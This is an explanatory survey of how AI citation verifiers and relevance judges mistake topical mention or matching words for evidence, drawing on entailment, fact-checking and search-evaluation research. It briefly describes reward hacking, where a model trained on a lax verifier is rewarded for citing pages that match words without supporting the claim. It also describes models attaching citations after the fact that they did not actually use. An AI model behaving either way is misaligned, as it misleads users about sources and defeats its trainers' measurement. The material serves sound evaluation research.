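# Topical mention and evidential support in AI verifiers

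## What it means for a text to support a claim

An AI verifier is a program that takes a claim and a text and returns a verdict on whether the text supports the claim. Companies and researchers use verifiers to check citations in answers from AI search tools, grade research agents' reports, and score a model's output during training. People can do the same work, but they have to open and read every source. Verifiers often accept a text because it is on the claim's topic or contains the words of the answer, even when it gives no reason to believe the claim.

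Here is a claim about an invented bridge: *Ines Moreau designed the Calder Bridge, which opened in 1931.* A search tool might attach any of these passages to it.

| Passage | Relation to the claim |
|---|---|
| The city chose Ines Moreau's design for the Calder Bridge in 1928, and the first traffic crossed it three years later. | Supports it |
| Ines Moreau designed the Calder Bridge, but floods held up the work and it opened in 1934. | Contradicts it |
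| Ines Moreau designed the Calder Bridge while teaching at the technical college. | Supports part of it |
| Ines Moreau joined the Institution of Engineers in 1931 and later wrote a history of the Calder Bridge. | Contains the answer string in another connection |
| The Calder Bridge carries two lanes of traffic, and the city repaints it every six years. | Is on the same topic |

A text supports a claim if a careful reader with ordinary background knowledge could conclude from it that the claim is true. The passage about the city's choice does this without containing "opened" or "1931", because the reader can add three years to 1928 and infer that the bridge opened when it first carried traffic. A text contradicts a claim if the two cannot both be true, as when the text gives 1934 as the opening year. A text partially supports a claim if it gives grounds for only part of it. The passage about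 the technical college, for example, shows who designed the bridge but not when it opened.

An answer string is the exact wording of an answer as it appears in a text. If the question is when the bridge opened, the answer string is "1931", and the passage about the Institution of Engineers contains it, along with the engineer's full name and the name of the bridge. But the passage gives no reason to think that she designed the bridge or that it opened in 1931. Topical mention is the broadest of these terms and covers any text that shares the claim's subject, names or words, whether or not the text bears on the claim's truth. All five passages are topical mentions, but only one supports the whole claim.

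Researchers have no common name for a text that is on topic but doesn't support the claim. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls it "irrelevant", meaning that it has no facts from which a reader could infer the answer. In the paper's example, the question is who played the Weasley brothers in Harry Potter, the answer names the twins James and Oliver Phelps, and the citation leads to a text about Chris Rankin, who played another brother in the same films. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 1,444 citations from information-science papers and labels a source "unrelated" if it is on another subject and "peripheral" if it is on a related topic but never states or discusses the claim.

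Other scales have no clear grade for a passage that is on topic but supports no part of the claim. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, has a track for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves passages and a language model uses them to write a cited answer. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives the three grades that human assessors used. The lowest, "No Support", is for a passage that is "completely irrelevant" and supports no part of the sentence. A repainting schedule is not completely irrelevant to the Calder Bridge, so an assessor who reads this definition literally has no grade for it and may choose "Partial Support".

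How much credit partial support gets is a matter of convention. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) keeps the previous year's weights, giving a citation 1 point for full support of its sentence, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. Thakur and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer in which one sentence has a fully supporting citation, one has a partially supporting citation and one has no citation. The answer scores 0.75 averaged over its two citations and 0.5 averaged over its three sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) explains that a sister track on report writing gives no credit for partial support because the grade does not record which part of the sentence lacks support. Under that rule, the same answer would score 0.5 over citations and 0.33 over sentences.

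A text can support one part of a claim and contradict another. The passage with the 1934 opening, for example, confirms the designer but contradicts the date. He et al. label such cases by the more serious error. They use "misreported" for a wrong value and "contradicted" for an opposite conclusion, and both labels take priority over "partially supported".

### Entailment and the "according to" test

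In linguistics, one sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. Few real citations would meet that standard. Language researchers relaxed it when they began to test programs on inference. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reproduces their guidelines for the first three rounds of a contest called Recognizing Textual Entailment. By the second round, a text entailed a hypothesis if a person who read the text would typically infer that the hypothesis was most likely true. The whole hypothesis had to follow from the text, but a very probable inference was enough, and annotators could assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive.

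In one pair from the contest, the text describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany, and the hypothesis is that he is a Wimbledon champion. Although Becker did win Wimbledon, the correct label is "not entailed" because nobody could learn that from the text.

Entailment datasets consist of tidy pairs of sentences. The output of a chatbot is messier, full of pronouns and fragments, and Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, adapted the idea to it under the name Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a test that human-labelled benchmarks later took up. A sentence *s*, in its context and at a given time, is attributable if four conditions hold:

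1. The system supplies, along with the sentence, specific parts *P* of some body of text.
2. The sentence has a clear meaning in its context.
3. That meaning, written out in full, is a declarative statement that can stand alone.
4. A generic hearer would, at a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to *P*, *s*", with *s* in its written-out form.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* uses a dialogue about George Harrison's first solo album as its running example. The system answers a question about his age with "he was 25 years old". That sentence can't be checked on its own because it doesn't identify the person or the time. In context, it means that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports this claim, even though the number 25 appears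 there only as a day of the month.

Human annotators apply the definition in two stages. They first see the output and any preceding dialogue, without the source, and answer whether they can interpret all of it. If they answer yes, they then see the source and judge whether it supports all of the information in the output. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source in the first stage, because readers otherwise tend to use what they have just read to interpret an ambiguous sentence. In the second stage, a misleading phrase, a missing piece of important context or a slightly altered detail is enough for a "no", and one unsupported span fails the entire output. Four of the five Calder passages would receive a "no", each for a different reason.

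These definitions don't settle how much knowledge or how many assumptions a reader may add to the text. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a text that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the theatrical versions. The contest guidelines would probably accept this as common knowledge, but the AIS instructions might not, because they rule out further assumptions. Two careful people can therefore disagree about whether a text supports a claim even if both have read the text correctly, and some of the disagreement between verifiers and human judges is likely to be of this kind.

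### Supported, refuted, not enough information

Fact-checking research usually works with three verdicts. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators had checked against Wikipedia and labelled Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. Under the guideline, annotators considered only the sentences they had selected and judged whether these gave a strong reason to believe the claim true or a stronger reason to believe it false. If they gave neither, annotators considered what information was missing.

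A different fact refutes a claim only when the two cannot both be true. In an example from Thorne and colleagues, the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, since one island cannot belong to both groups. In another, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships. They wanted more explicit evidence for that, such as a report that she had been refused Canadian citizenship. Hu and colleagues require less. Their example of a contradiction pairs the answer that George Pal directed a production called Puppetoons with a text saying that Arnold Leibovit directed the 1987 film *The Puppetoon Movie*. Both could be true, so the verdict under Thorne and colleagues' standard would be NotEnoughInfo.

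A text that states a different fact often doesn't refute a claim, and a text that doesn't address the claim is even less likely to. The passage about the technical college contains no date, so it is not evidence that the bridge did not open in 1931. A complete list of the bridges that opened in 1931 would count against the claim if the Calder Bridge were not on it, but very few cited texts are complete in that way.

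In *LLMpedia* (2026), Saeed and Razniewski had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory and then checked the individual claims. For gpt-5-mini, on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. If the only labels were "supported" and "not supported", the last two figures would combine into a failure rate of almost 32%, and a reader might think the model was wrong about a third of the time. Of the claims that Wikipedia either supported or refuted, about 98% were supported.

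Many datasets use one label for claims the source contradicts and claims it merely fails to support. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of tests for factual consistency, counts FEVER's supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent. This does little harm when checking a citation, which should fail in both cases, but it does harm if someone later assumes that the claims that failed are false.

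In FEVER, NotEnoughInfo means that Wikipedia as a whole doesn't contain enough information to settle the claim, whereas a verifier given one passage can report only on that passage. Some schemes also add a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence, because sources disagree. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses this verdict for claims taken from the web but merges it into "not enough information" for the Wikipedia claims, whose reference labels don't include it.

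### Truth, support and use

A "pass" verdict on a citation shows at most that the text supports the claim. Readers easily take it to mean also that the claim is true and that the model relied on the text when it wrote the claim.

Whether a text supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. In the Becker pair, the claim is true but the text does not support it. A newspaper that misprinted the year the Calder Bridge opened would support the false date. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that AIS does not judge whether a statement is factual, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber's survey of 134 papers on text generation with evidence, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, also lists attribution and correctness as separate dimensions of evaluation.

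Whether a model used a text is harder to observe than whether the text supports the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the cited text was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A model can produce "The capital of Germany is Berlin" from parametric knowledge, which is what it retains from training, and then attach a document that fits. If the document contains the fact, the citation is supportive but unfaithful, and comparing the claim with the text will not reveal the problem. If the document only remarks on Berlin's night-life, the citation also fails on support, and the model could only have chosen it because it contains the answer string "Berlin".

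Answering the causal question requires an intervention. Wallat and colleagues copied short phrases from a model's answer into other passages and ran the model again. When they altered a passage that the system had rated relevant but had not cited, the model (Command R+) cited it in 57% of the cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer. This is a raw rate for a single model, and they did no control run without the phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with such a control on a smaller model. In one case they appended four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model gave the same answer as before but cited the cartoon summary instead of the article on Ledger. Citations moved in this way for 9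 to 15% of the claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia and for 3% on a set drawn from the web.

The two studies differ in the model used, the length of the planted phrase and which reruns they count, so the lower figures do not show that the 57% is wrong. Both studies give reason to doubt that a citation records where an answer came from.

### What a verifier computes

The simplest verifiers match words. They count how many words of the claim occur in the text, often giving rare words more weight, and pass the text if the score is high enough. Schreieder and colleagues found one such score, ROUGE-L, in 31 studies. Without its common words, the Calder claim has seven words: Ines, Moreau, designed, Calder, Bridge, opened, 1931. The passage that contradicts the claim contains six of them. The passages about the college and the Institution of Engineers contain five each, the supporting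 passage contains four, and the one about repainting contains two. Any threshold low enough to pass the supporting passage also passes the three passages that score higher.

A trained entailment model takes the text and the claim and scores each of a few labels, typically entailment, neutral and contradiction. It learns to do this from examples that people have labelled. In one large collection that Poliak describes, a caption about a woman on the phone next to a dog entails that she is on the phone, is neutral on whether she is walking her dog, and contradicts the claim that she is asleep. Such a model can in principle learn that a mismatch between "1934" and "1931" matters more than six shared words. Whether it does depends on the training examples, most of all the neutral ones. Schreieder and colleagues count 33 studies that score citations with an entailment model.

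An LLM judge is a general language model with a prompt that turns it into a verifier. Thakur and colleagues used GPT-4o and gave it one sentence and one passage at a time. In the prompt, they suggested the "according to" test, defined full, partial and no support, and asked for only the label. The judge generates a continuation of that prompt, so everything the model has learned can affect the label, including its parametric knowledge of whether the claim is true. A judge may therefore pass the night-life document because the claim that Berlin is the capital is true, even though the document doesn't support it.

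Some judges return more than a label. In the system of Pavlíček and colleagues, the judge gives a verdict, a stance and a confidence for each passage, the share of the claim that the evidence covers, and a written justification. Program code then checks whether these are consistent. In one run, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity, and the retrieved sentence said that it honours them. In its reasoning, the judge concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, and it marked the passage accordingly, but it entered "supported" as the verdict. Because no passage was marked as supporting the claim, the program changed the verdict to "not enough information", when the correct verdict was "refuted".

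### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. A verifier's verdicts can easily be converted into rewards. The reward can be 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise, or the share of an answer's citations that pass. It can also come from a rubric, a list of criteria for one question. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the program adds up the results.

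Reward hacking is when a trained model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was supposed to measure. If the verifier passes the Institution of Engineers passage, a page with the right names and year but no evidence earns as much reward as a page with evidence, and is usually easier to find. The model doesn't have to intend to cheat, because training strengthens whatever scored well. How far training goes in the wrong direction depends on how often the verifier errs and how easily the model can produce the texts it errs on.

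A reward can also leave a behaviour unchanged because it doesn't measure that behaviour. Khan and Bhuyan compared a base model with three search agents that other groups had trained from it, using rewards that check only the final answer. They found no improvement in citation faithfulness, and their study would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points.

### False acceptance and false rejection

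A verifier can go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance passes a citation or criterion that should fail, and a false rejection fails one that should pass. With invented counts for 100 citations:

| | Should pass | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes it | 54 | 10 |
| Verifier fails it | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The false acceptance rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and the false rejection rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. The overall accuracy of 84% doesn't show either rate. A program that passed every citation would be 60% accurate on this set, with a false acceptance rate of 100%. The denominator also matters, because some authors report bad citations as a share of all passed citations, which here is 10 out of 64, or about 16%, while others report the 25%.

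"False positive" is easy to misread here because its meaning depends on what a paper treats as the positive result. If a verifier is meant to confirm support, a false positive is a false acceptance. If it is meant to flag bad citations, as the system of He and colleagues is, the positive result is naturally a flag, so a false positive is a false rejection.

Errors among three verdicts do not correspond exactly to these two. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 claims that the benchmarks mark as supported or refuted but their system labelled "not enough information". In 33 of them, the judge had the complete evidence in its input. The judge itself chose that label in 15 of these, and the program's checks overturned its definite verdict in the other 18. Giving a supported claim this label is a false rejection. With a refuted claim, such as the Labor Day claim, the citation fails under either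 label, so a pass-or-fail count does not show the mistake.

The way a benchmark treats partial support also affects a verifier's measured error rates. If the benchmark's labelers change partly supported citations from "should pass" to "should fail", some of the verifier's correct acceptances become false acceptances, even though the verifier has not changed.

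## Training labels that counted word matches as evidence

To train a model to recognise supporting passages, developers need thousands of passages, each labelled for whether it supports the answer. Labelling them by hand is slow, so researchers have often used a program that counts a passage as evidence if it contains the answer string. Labelling text automatically by matching it against known answers or facts is called distant supervision.

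### The DrQA procedure

Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, describe the procedure in full for DrQA, a system that answers questions from about five million Wikipedia articles. DrQA has a retriever, which picks articles, and a reader, which picks out the words in them that answer the question. They had four sets of questions. In one, SQuAD, every question came with the paragraph that an annotator had written it from. The other three had only questions and answers, so a program found training paragraphs for them in these steps:

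1. Retrieve the five articles that best match the question.
2. Discard every paragraph that does not contain the exact answer string.
3. Discard paragraphs under 25 or over 1,500 characters, and any that lack the names in the question.
4. Wherever the answer occurs, count the words and word pairs that the question shares with a 20-word window of the paragraph.
5. Keep up to five paragraphs with the highest counts and add them to the training set as correct examples. If no paragraph shares any words with the question, drop the question.

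Suppose the question is when the Calder Bridge opened and the answer on file is "1931". The passage about Ines Moreau joining the Institution of Engineers in 1931 passes every step, because it contains the year, names the bridge and shares several words with the question. The passage that does support the date gives it only as three years after 1928, so the program rejects it at step 2.

The labels still improved the reader's accuracy. A reader trained on SQuAD alone got 11.8% of the questions in WebQuestions exactly right, and adding the matched paragraphs raised this to 20.7%. Scores on the other question sets improved too. But Chen and colleagues scored the reader on whether it returned the right answer string, which it can do from a paragraph that gives no reason to believe the answer. Their score for the retriever had the same problem, since it counted a search as successful if the answer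 string appeared anywhere in the top five articles.

### Two names in one sentence

Chen and colleagues took the method from relation extraction, the task of finding facts such as who was born where, and credit a 2009 paper by Mintz and colleagues. In relation extraction, the known facts come from a database. *False Positive and Cross-relation Signals in Distant Supervision Data* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2017) states the method's underlying assumption that if the database records a relation between two terms, any sentence containing both terms probably expresses that relation.

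They tested this on 2,500 automatically labelled sentences. Fifteen crowd workers read each sentence and chose which of 16 relations it expressed, if any, and the majority vote served as the correct answer. Error rates varied widely across the relations. The two worst were "place of death" and "origin", each with more than 90% of its automatic labels wrong in the half of the sentences used for error analysis. One sentence says that Tony McKay moved to New York City at 17 to study architecture, and the program labelled it as evidence that he died there. People often die where they have lived, so the database held both facts about the same person and place, and the program attached both to every sentence that named the two.

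Older question-answering systems used matching in a way that is easier to defend. *Retrieving and Reading* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) reports that a system could check a candidate answer by searching the web and counting the documents that contained both the question's terms and the answer. The more documents it found, the more likely the answer was to be correct, and this worked fairly well. The count is evidence about the answer because a wrong answer will usually appear with the question's terms less often. But it is very weak evidence that any particular document supports the answer, which is what distant supervision takes a match to show.

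### Checking the labels by hand

Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021), in *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, checked how often passages that contain an answer string also give evidence for the answer. They took 20 training questions from Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers from Wikipedia. For each question, at least one of the top three retrieved passages contained the answer string. In 30% of the cases, the passages with the string gave no evidence for the answer.

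In one example, the question is who is in charge of enforcing the Pendleton Act of 1883, and the answer is the United States Civil Service Commission. The matching passage mentions only that the man who wrote the act later became the commission's first chairman. In another, the question is who developed the first periodic table with eight columns, and the answer on file is Dmitri Mendeleev. The matching passage names him but then describes how John Newlands sorted the elements into eight groups.

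The 30% figure is good evidence that the problem is common, but an unreliable estimate of how often it occurs. If each question is one case, 30% is 6 out of 20, which gives a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of roughly 15% to 52%. The figure also covers only passages near the top of the search results, which should be the most relevant ones.

Now take a model that looks for the answer string and ignores everything else, and compare it with a careful reader on these 20 questions:

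| | Agrees with the string-match labels | Agrees with the hand check |
|---|---|---|
| Model that looks only for the string | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Careful reader | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The string matcher scores perfectly on the labels but gets six questions wrong. Training on these labels would penalise a model for getting those six right. A test set labelled by the same program wouldn't expose the problem, because it would rank the string matcher above the careful reader.

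Asai and colleagues then trained a separate model to label passages, using passages that people had marked in Natural Questions. They added examples by removing one retrieved passage at a time and rerunning a question-answering model. If the model failed only when a particular passage was missing, they counted that passage as evidence. They checked a sample of the new labels by hand and found that 95% of the accepted passages gave enough evidence, while 96% of those rejected despite containing the answer string did not. A passage's text therefore usually holds enough information to tell whether it supports the answer or only contains the answer string.

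The better labels made little difference to the final answers. On Natural Questions, the system got 46.9% of answers exactly right with no training on evidence, 47.3% when it also learned to predict string-match labels, and 47.9% with the new labels. This may be part of why researchers used string matching to label evidence for so long, because those who measured only answers would have seen little improvement from replacing it.

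A match can also mislead within a single document. *Probabilistic Assumptions Matter* (Cheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions paired with documents that probably contain the answers. The answer, "Joan Rivers", occurs three times in the document, but only two of the occurrences support it. The dataset also wrongly accepts "Diary of a Mad Diva" as another name for the answer, and that string occurs once. A program that looks for any accepted string therefore finds four matches, only two of which support the answer.

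Cheng and colleagues compare three assumptions a developer can make about such matches: every match is correct, every paragraph with a match has at least one correct match, or the document has at least one correct match. Only the last is true of the Joan Rivers document, because the only match in its second paragraph is the wrong name.

The choice of assumption changes what training rewards. Under the first assumption, training maximises the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the matches. A model that gives 49% to each of two good matches and 1% to each of two bad ones scores −10.6, while a model that gives 25% to all four scores −5.5. Training therefore rewards the model that can't tell good matches from bad. Under the third assumption, training maximises the log of the summed probability, which is 0 for both models. Since this document no longer separates the two, the model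 has to learn the difference between good and bad matches from other examples. Even the third assumption fails when no match in the document supports the answer.

Benchmarks can have the same flaw in their answer keys. Data attribution methods try to trace a fact that a language model states back to the training examples responsible for it. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan et al., 2025) tested several of them on FTRACE, an older benchmark in which the correct training examples often share wording with the fact. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a word-matching score called BM25 placed 87% of the correct examples in its top 50. Among the methods that estimate an example's influence from the model's gradients, the best placed 26% there, and another, LESS, placed 4%.

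Jiao and colleagues then removed each method's ten top-ranked examples and retrained the model. It stated the facts correctly 39% of the time after BM25's removals and 29% after LESS's, so LESS was better at finding the examples the model depended on. They also built a new benchmark by swapping entities in some of the training examples, such as Canada for Italy, so that models learned false facts from known sources. BM25 found 31% of the correct examples on this benchmark, and the best gradient-based method found 63%. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so word overlap may not account for the whole reversal.

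### Word overlap in entailment data

People labelled the large entailment datasets, so distant supervision can't explain why models trained on them still came to treat shared words as entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS to show this behaviour in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They suspected that models followed the rule that a text entails any hypothesis made up of words from the text. This rule gives the right verdict on the first pair below and the wrong one on the second.

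| Text | Hypothesis | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | No |

HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. Under the first, a text entails any unbroken run of its own words, but "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't entail "The actor danced". Under the second, a text entails any complete clause or phrase inside it, but "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't entail "The artist slept". For each of the three versions, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule works and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model couldn't get the answer from knowing, for example, that books don't read students.

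They tested four models trained on MNLI, whose 392,702 training pairs use hypotheses written by crowd workers. One of them, BERT, was among the best language models at the time and scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four models were right on nearly every entailed pair. On pairs that were not entailed, the models scored below 10% in most categories, where random guessing would give 50%. For a verifier, that would be a false acceptance rate above 90%. BERT got none of the pairs right when the only change was swapping the subject and object.

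The sentences are odd, and some are hard for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so they weren't following the overlap rule.

The rule is attractive because it usually works. People who write a true statement about a text tend to reuse its words. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the text, and found that 2,158 (89%) were entailed and 261 were not. The 261 exceptions make up about 0.07% of the training set. If the test set has a similar share, a model could get them all wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the text but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model can handle them by adding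 a second crude rule about negation and keeping the first. Shared words also help with ordinary questions. When Chen and colleagues removed the two inputs showing which words in a paragraph matched or resembled words in the question, the score of DrQA's reader on SQuAD fell from 78.8 to 59.4.

The training data seems to be the main cause. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the training set and retrained the models. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly. The improvement extended to some, but not all, of the kinds of sentence they had left out of the extra training. When they withheld passive sentences that were entailed but kept similar ones that were not, BERT labeled every withheld pair as not entailed, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

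### Later models on HANS

Models with standard training still often mistake word overlap for entailment. In *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding such shortcuts, a BERT model trained this way scores 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS. The fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, although only half are entailed.

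Results for prompted language models are much more mixed. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave several of them 3,000 HANS pairs for each version of the rule. These are the percentages they got right when the prompt contained no worked examples and didn't ask for reasoning:

| Model | Any shared words, entailed | Any shared words, not entailed | Unbroken run of words, not entailed | Complete clause, not entailed |
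|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.0 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

LLaMA2-Chat-13B behaves much like the 2019 models. GPT-4 made no mistakes on the non-entailed pairs in the broadest category but wrongly accepted about a quarter of those with an unbroken run of words. Mistral-7B instead rejects many entailed pairs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score on the clause pairs to 94.0% but lowered its score on the unbroken runs to 61.3%. In one case, Gemini-Pro was given a sentence saying that the manager near the professor had recommended the bankers, and its reasoning treated this as equivalent to the professor having recommended them.

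HANS had been public for five years by then, so some of these models may have been trained on it, which would make their good scores less impressive. Small models can still do badly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives a score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, barely better than guessing, though we can't tell from an overall score whether the model accepts too much or guesses at random.

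These studies don't show that today's LLM judges pass a citation because its words match. A flaw in a dataset shows that models trained on that dataset had a shortcut that worked, but LLM judges are trained on far more than MNLI or DrQA's paragraphs. HANS does test behaviour directly, but it uses short artificial sentences, which are very different from a web page and a cited claim.

The most recent dataset study leaves the question open. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed every noun from entailment pairs and tested eight language models on what was left. The seven that answer without reasoning first kept 36 to 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14 to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers set out to fool strong models. To rule out memorised test items, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made new pairs, some in MNLI's style and some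 without its best-known giveaways. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others, so they can exploit such cues. With the nouns left in, they got 93 to 98% of the pairs without giveaways right, so they can also judge entailment without those cues.

The cues in that study are words in the hypothesis itself, such as "not" and "never", rather than overlap between hypothesis and text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis mention overlap as a possible further cue but do not test it. Overlap is hard to test on ordinary data because a passage that supports a claim usually shares its words, so a judge that looks for evidence will mostly give the same verdicts as one that only matches words. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to add matching words to a text without adding evidence.

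## Experiments that add matching words without adding evidence

Search research offers the most direct tests of this kind, because language models there now grade how relevant a passage is to a query, a job people used to do. The usual scale comes from TREC's Deep Learning Track. A 0 means the passage has nothing to do with the query, a 1 means it seems related but doesn't answer it, a 2 means it has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material, and a 3 means it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer. A relevance judge sees a question instead of a claim, so it doesn't judge support. But the difference between a 1 and a 2 is close to the difference between topical mention and evidence, and TREC counts only 2s and 3s as relevant when it needs a yes-or-no label.

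### Grades above the human ones

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models judge passages from the track's 2019 and 2020 collections, which human assessors had already graded. The table gives the percentage of passages that each model rated higher than the human assessor did, first on the four-point scale and then with only "relevant" and "non-relevant" as options.

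| Model | Four-point, 2019 | Four-point, 2020 | Yes or no, 2019 | Yes or no, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.8 | 66.5 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.7 | 51.1 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.2 | 55.1 | 21.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47.0 | 44.6 | 20.6 | 23.4 |

Errors in the other direction were rarer, at 2 to 11% of passages on the yes-or-no task. These figures are shares of all passages, so the false acceptance rates must be higher than the table's yes-or-no figures.

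Most of the overgrading on the four-point scale was small. The models seldom gave a 3 to a passage that the assessor had graded 0, but they often gave it a 1 or a 2. Their confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes. On the 2019 collection, Gemma assigned an average probability of 0.989 to its wrong acceptances and 0.987 to its correct ones.

But a model isn't always wrong when it grades a passage higher than people do. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar gap for a much stronger model, GPT-5.1. The average human grade was 0.79, while the model averaged 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it. The paper argues that many of the disputed passages are relevant in ways the annotators missed. If so, part of the gap comes from human grades that are too low. An experimenter can avoid this problem by altering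 passages in a known way, so that the right grade is clear in advance.

### Putting the query into the passage

In an early study of this problem, *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade passages from the 2021 and 2022 collections. They noticed that the wrongly accepted passages often contained the query's words. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of those words on average, compared with 69% for the ones it correctly rejected. The difference is modest and could have other causes.

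So they made passages that could not be relevant by drawing 100 words at random from a collection of English texts and inserting the query somewhere in the middle. With the shortest of three prompts, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant". It made fewer such errors with the two longer prompts, one of which asked for an explanation and the other for a judgement of how useful the passage would be in a report. It also made fewer when they scattered the query's words through the passage instead of inserting the query whole.

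They then inserted queries into real passages that both the human assessor and the model had graded 0. GPT-4 raised its grade more often for these than for the nonsense, but usually only to 1. A 1 means that a passage seems related to the query but doesn't answer it. That describes a passage with the query inserted, so it's debatable whether these 1s are errors. The 2s and 3s are clear false acceptances.

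GPT-4o was largely unaffected by the inserted words, especially when the surrounding text was nonsense. Judges are usually chosen for their agreement with human assessors, but this agreement only partly predicted which judges would be unaffected. The shortest prompt produced judgments that agreed well with the assessors' but were noticeably more affected by the inserted words.

### An answer without the words, and the words without an answer

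These insertions leave a gap, because they never show how much credit the same judge gives to a real answer. Yu and colleagues filled it by writing three different sentences for each query and placing one at a time at the start of passages that both the assessor and the model had graded non-relevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentences were:

| Type | Has the query's words? | Answers it? | Inserted sentence |
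|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | No | Yes | "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan", with a few more words |
| Words only | Yes | No | A sentence presenting "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping |
| Query only | Yes | No | "do goldfish grow" |

A judge that grades on evidence should raise its grade for the first sentence but not for the other two. Gemma instead gave the words-only sentence about as much credit as the real answer, and it graded most passages "perfectly relevant" once they contained the query. Qwen's grades mostly stayed at 0 for the words-only sentence, and both Qwen and Mistral were fairly resistant to the inserted query. So word matching can dominate a judge's grades, but it doesn't have to, even in a model with only seven or eight billion parameters.

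Most of the models gave the real answer a 1 or a 2, and rarely a 3. Yu and colleagues read this as a failure to recognise meaning without matching words. Only the 1s fit that reading, because an answer buried in an otherwise irrelevant passage deserves a 2 under the track's definitions. The goldfish sentence is also hard because a reader has to know that an orange cyprinid is a goldfish.

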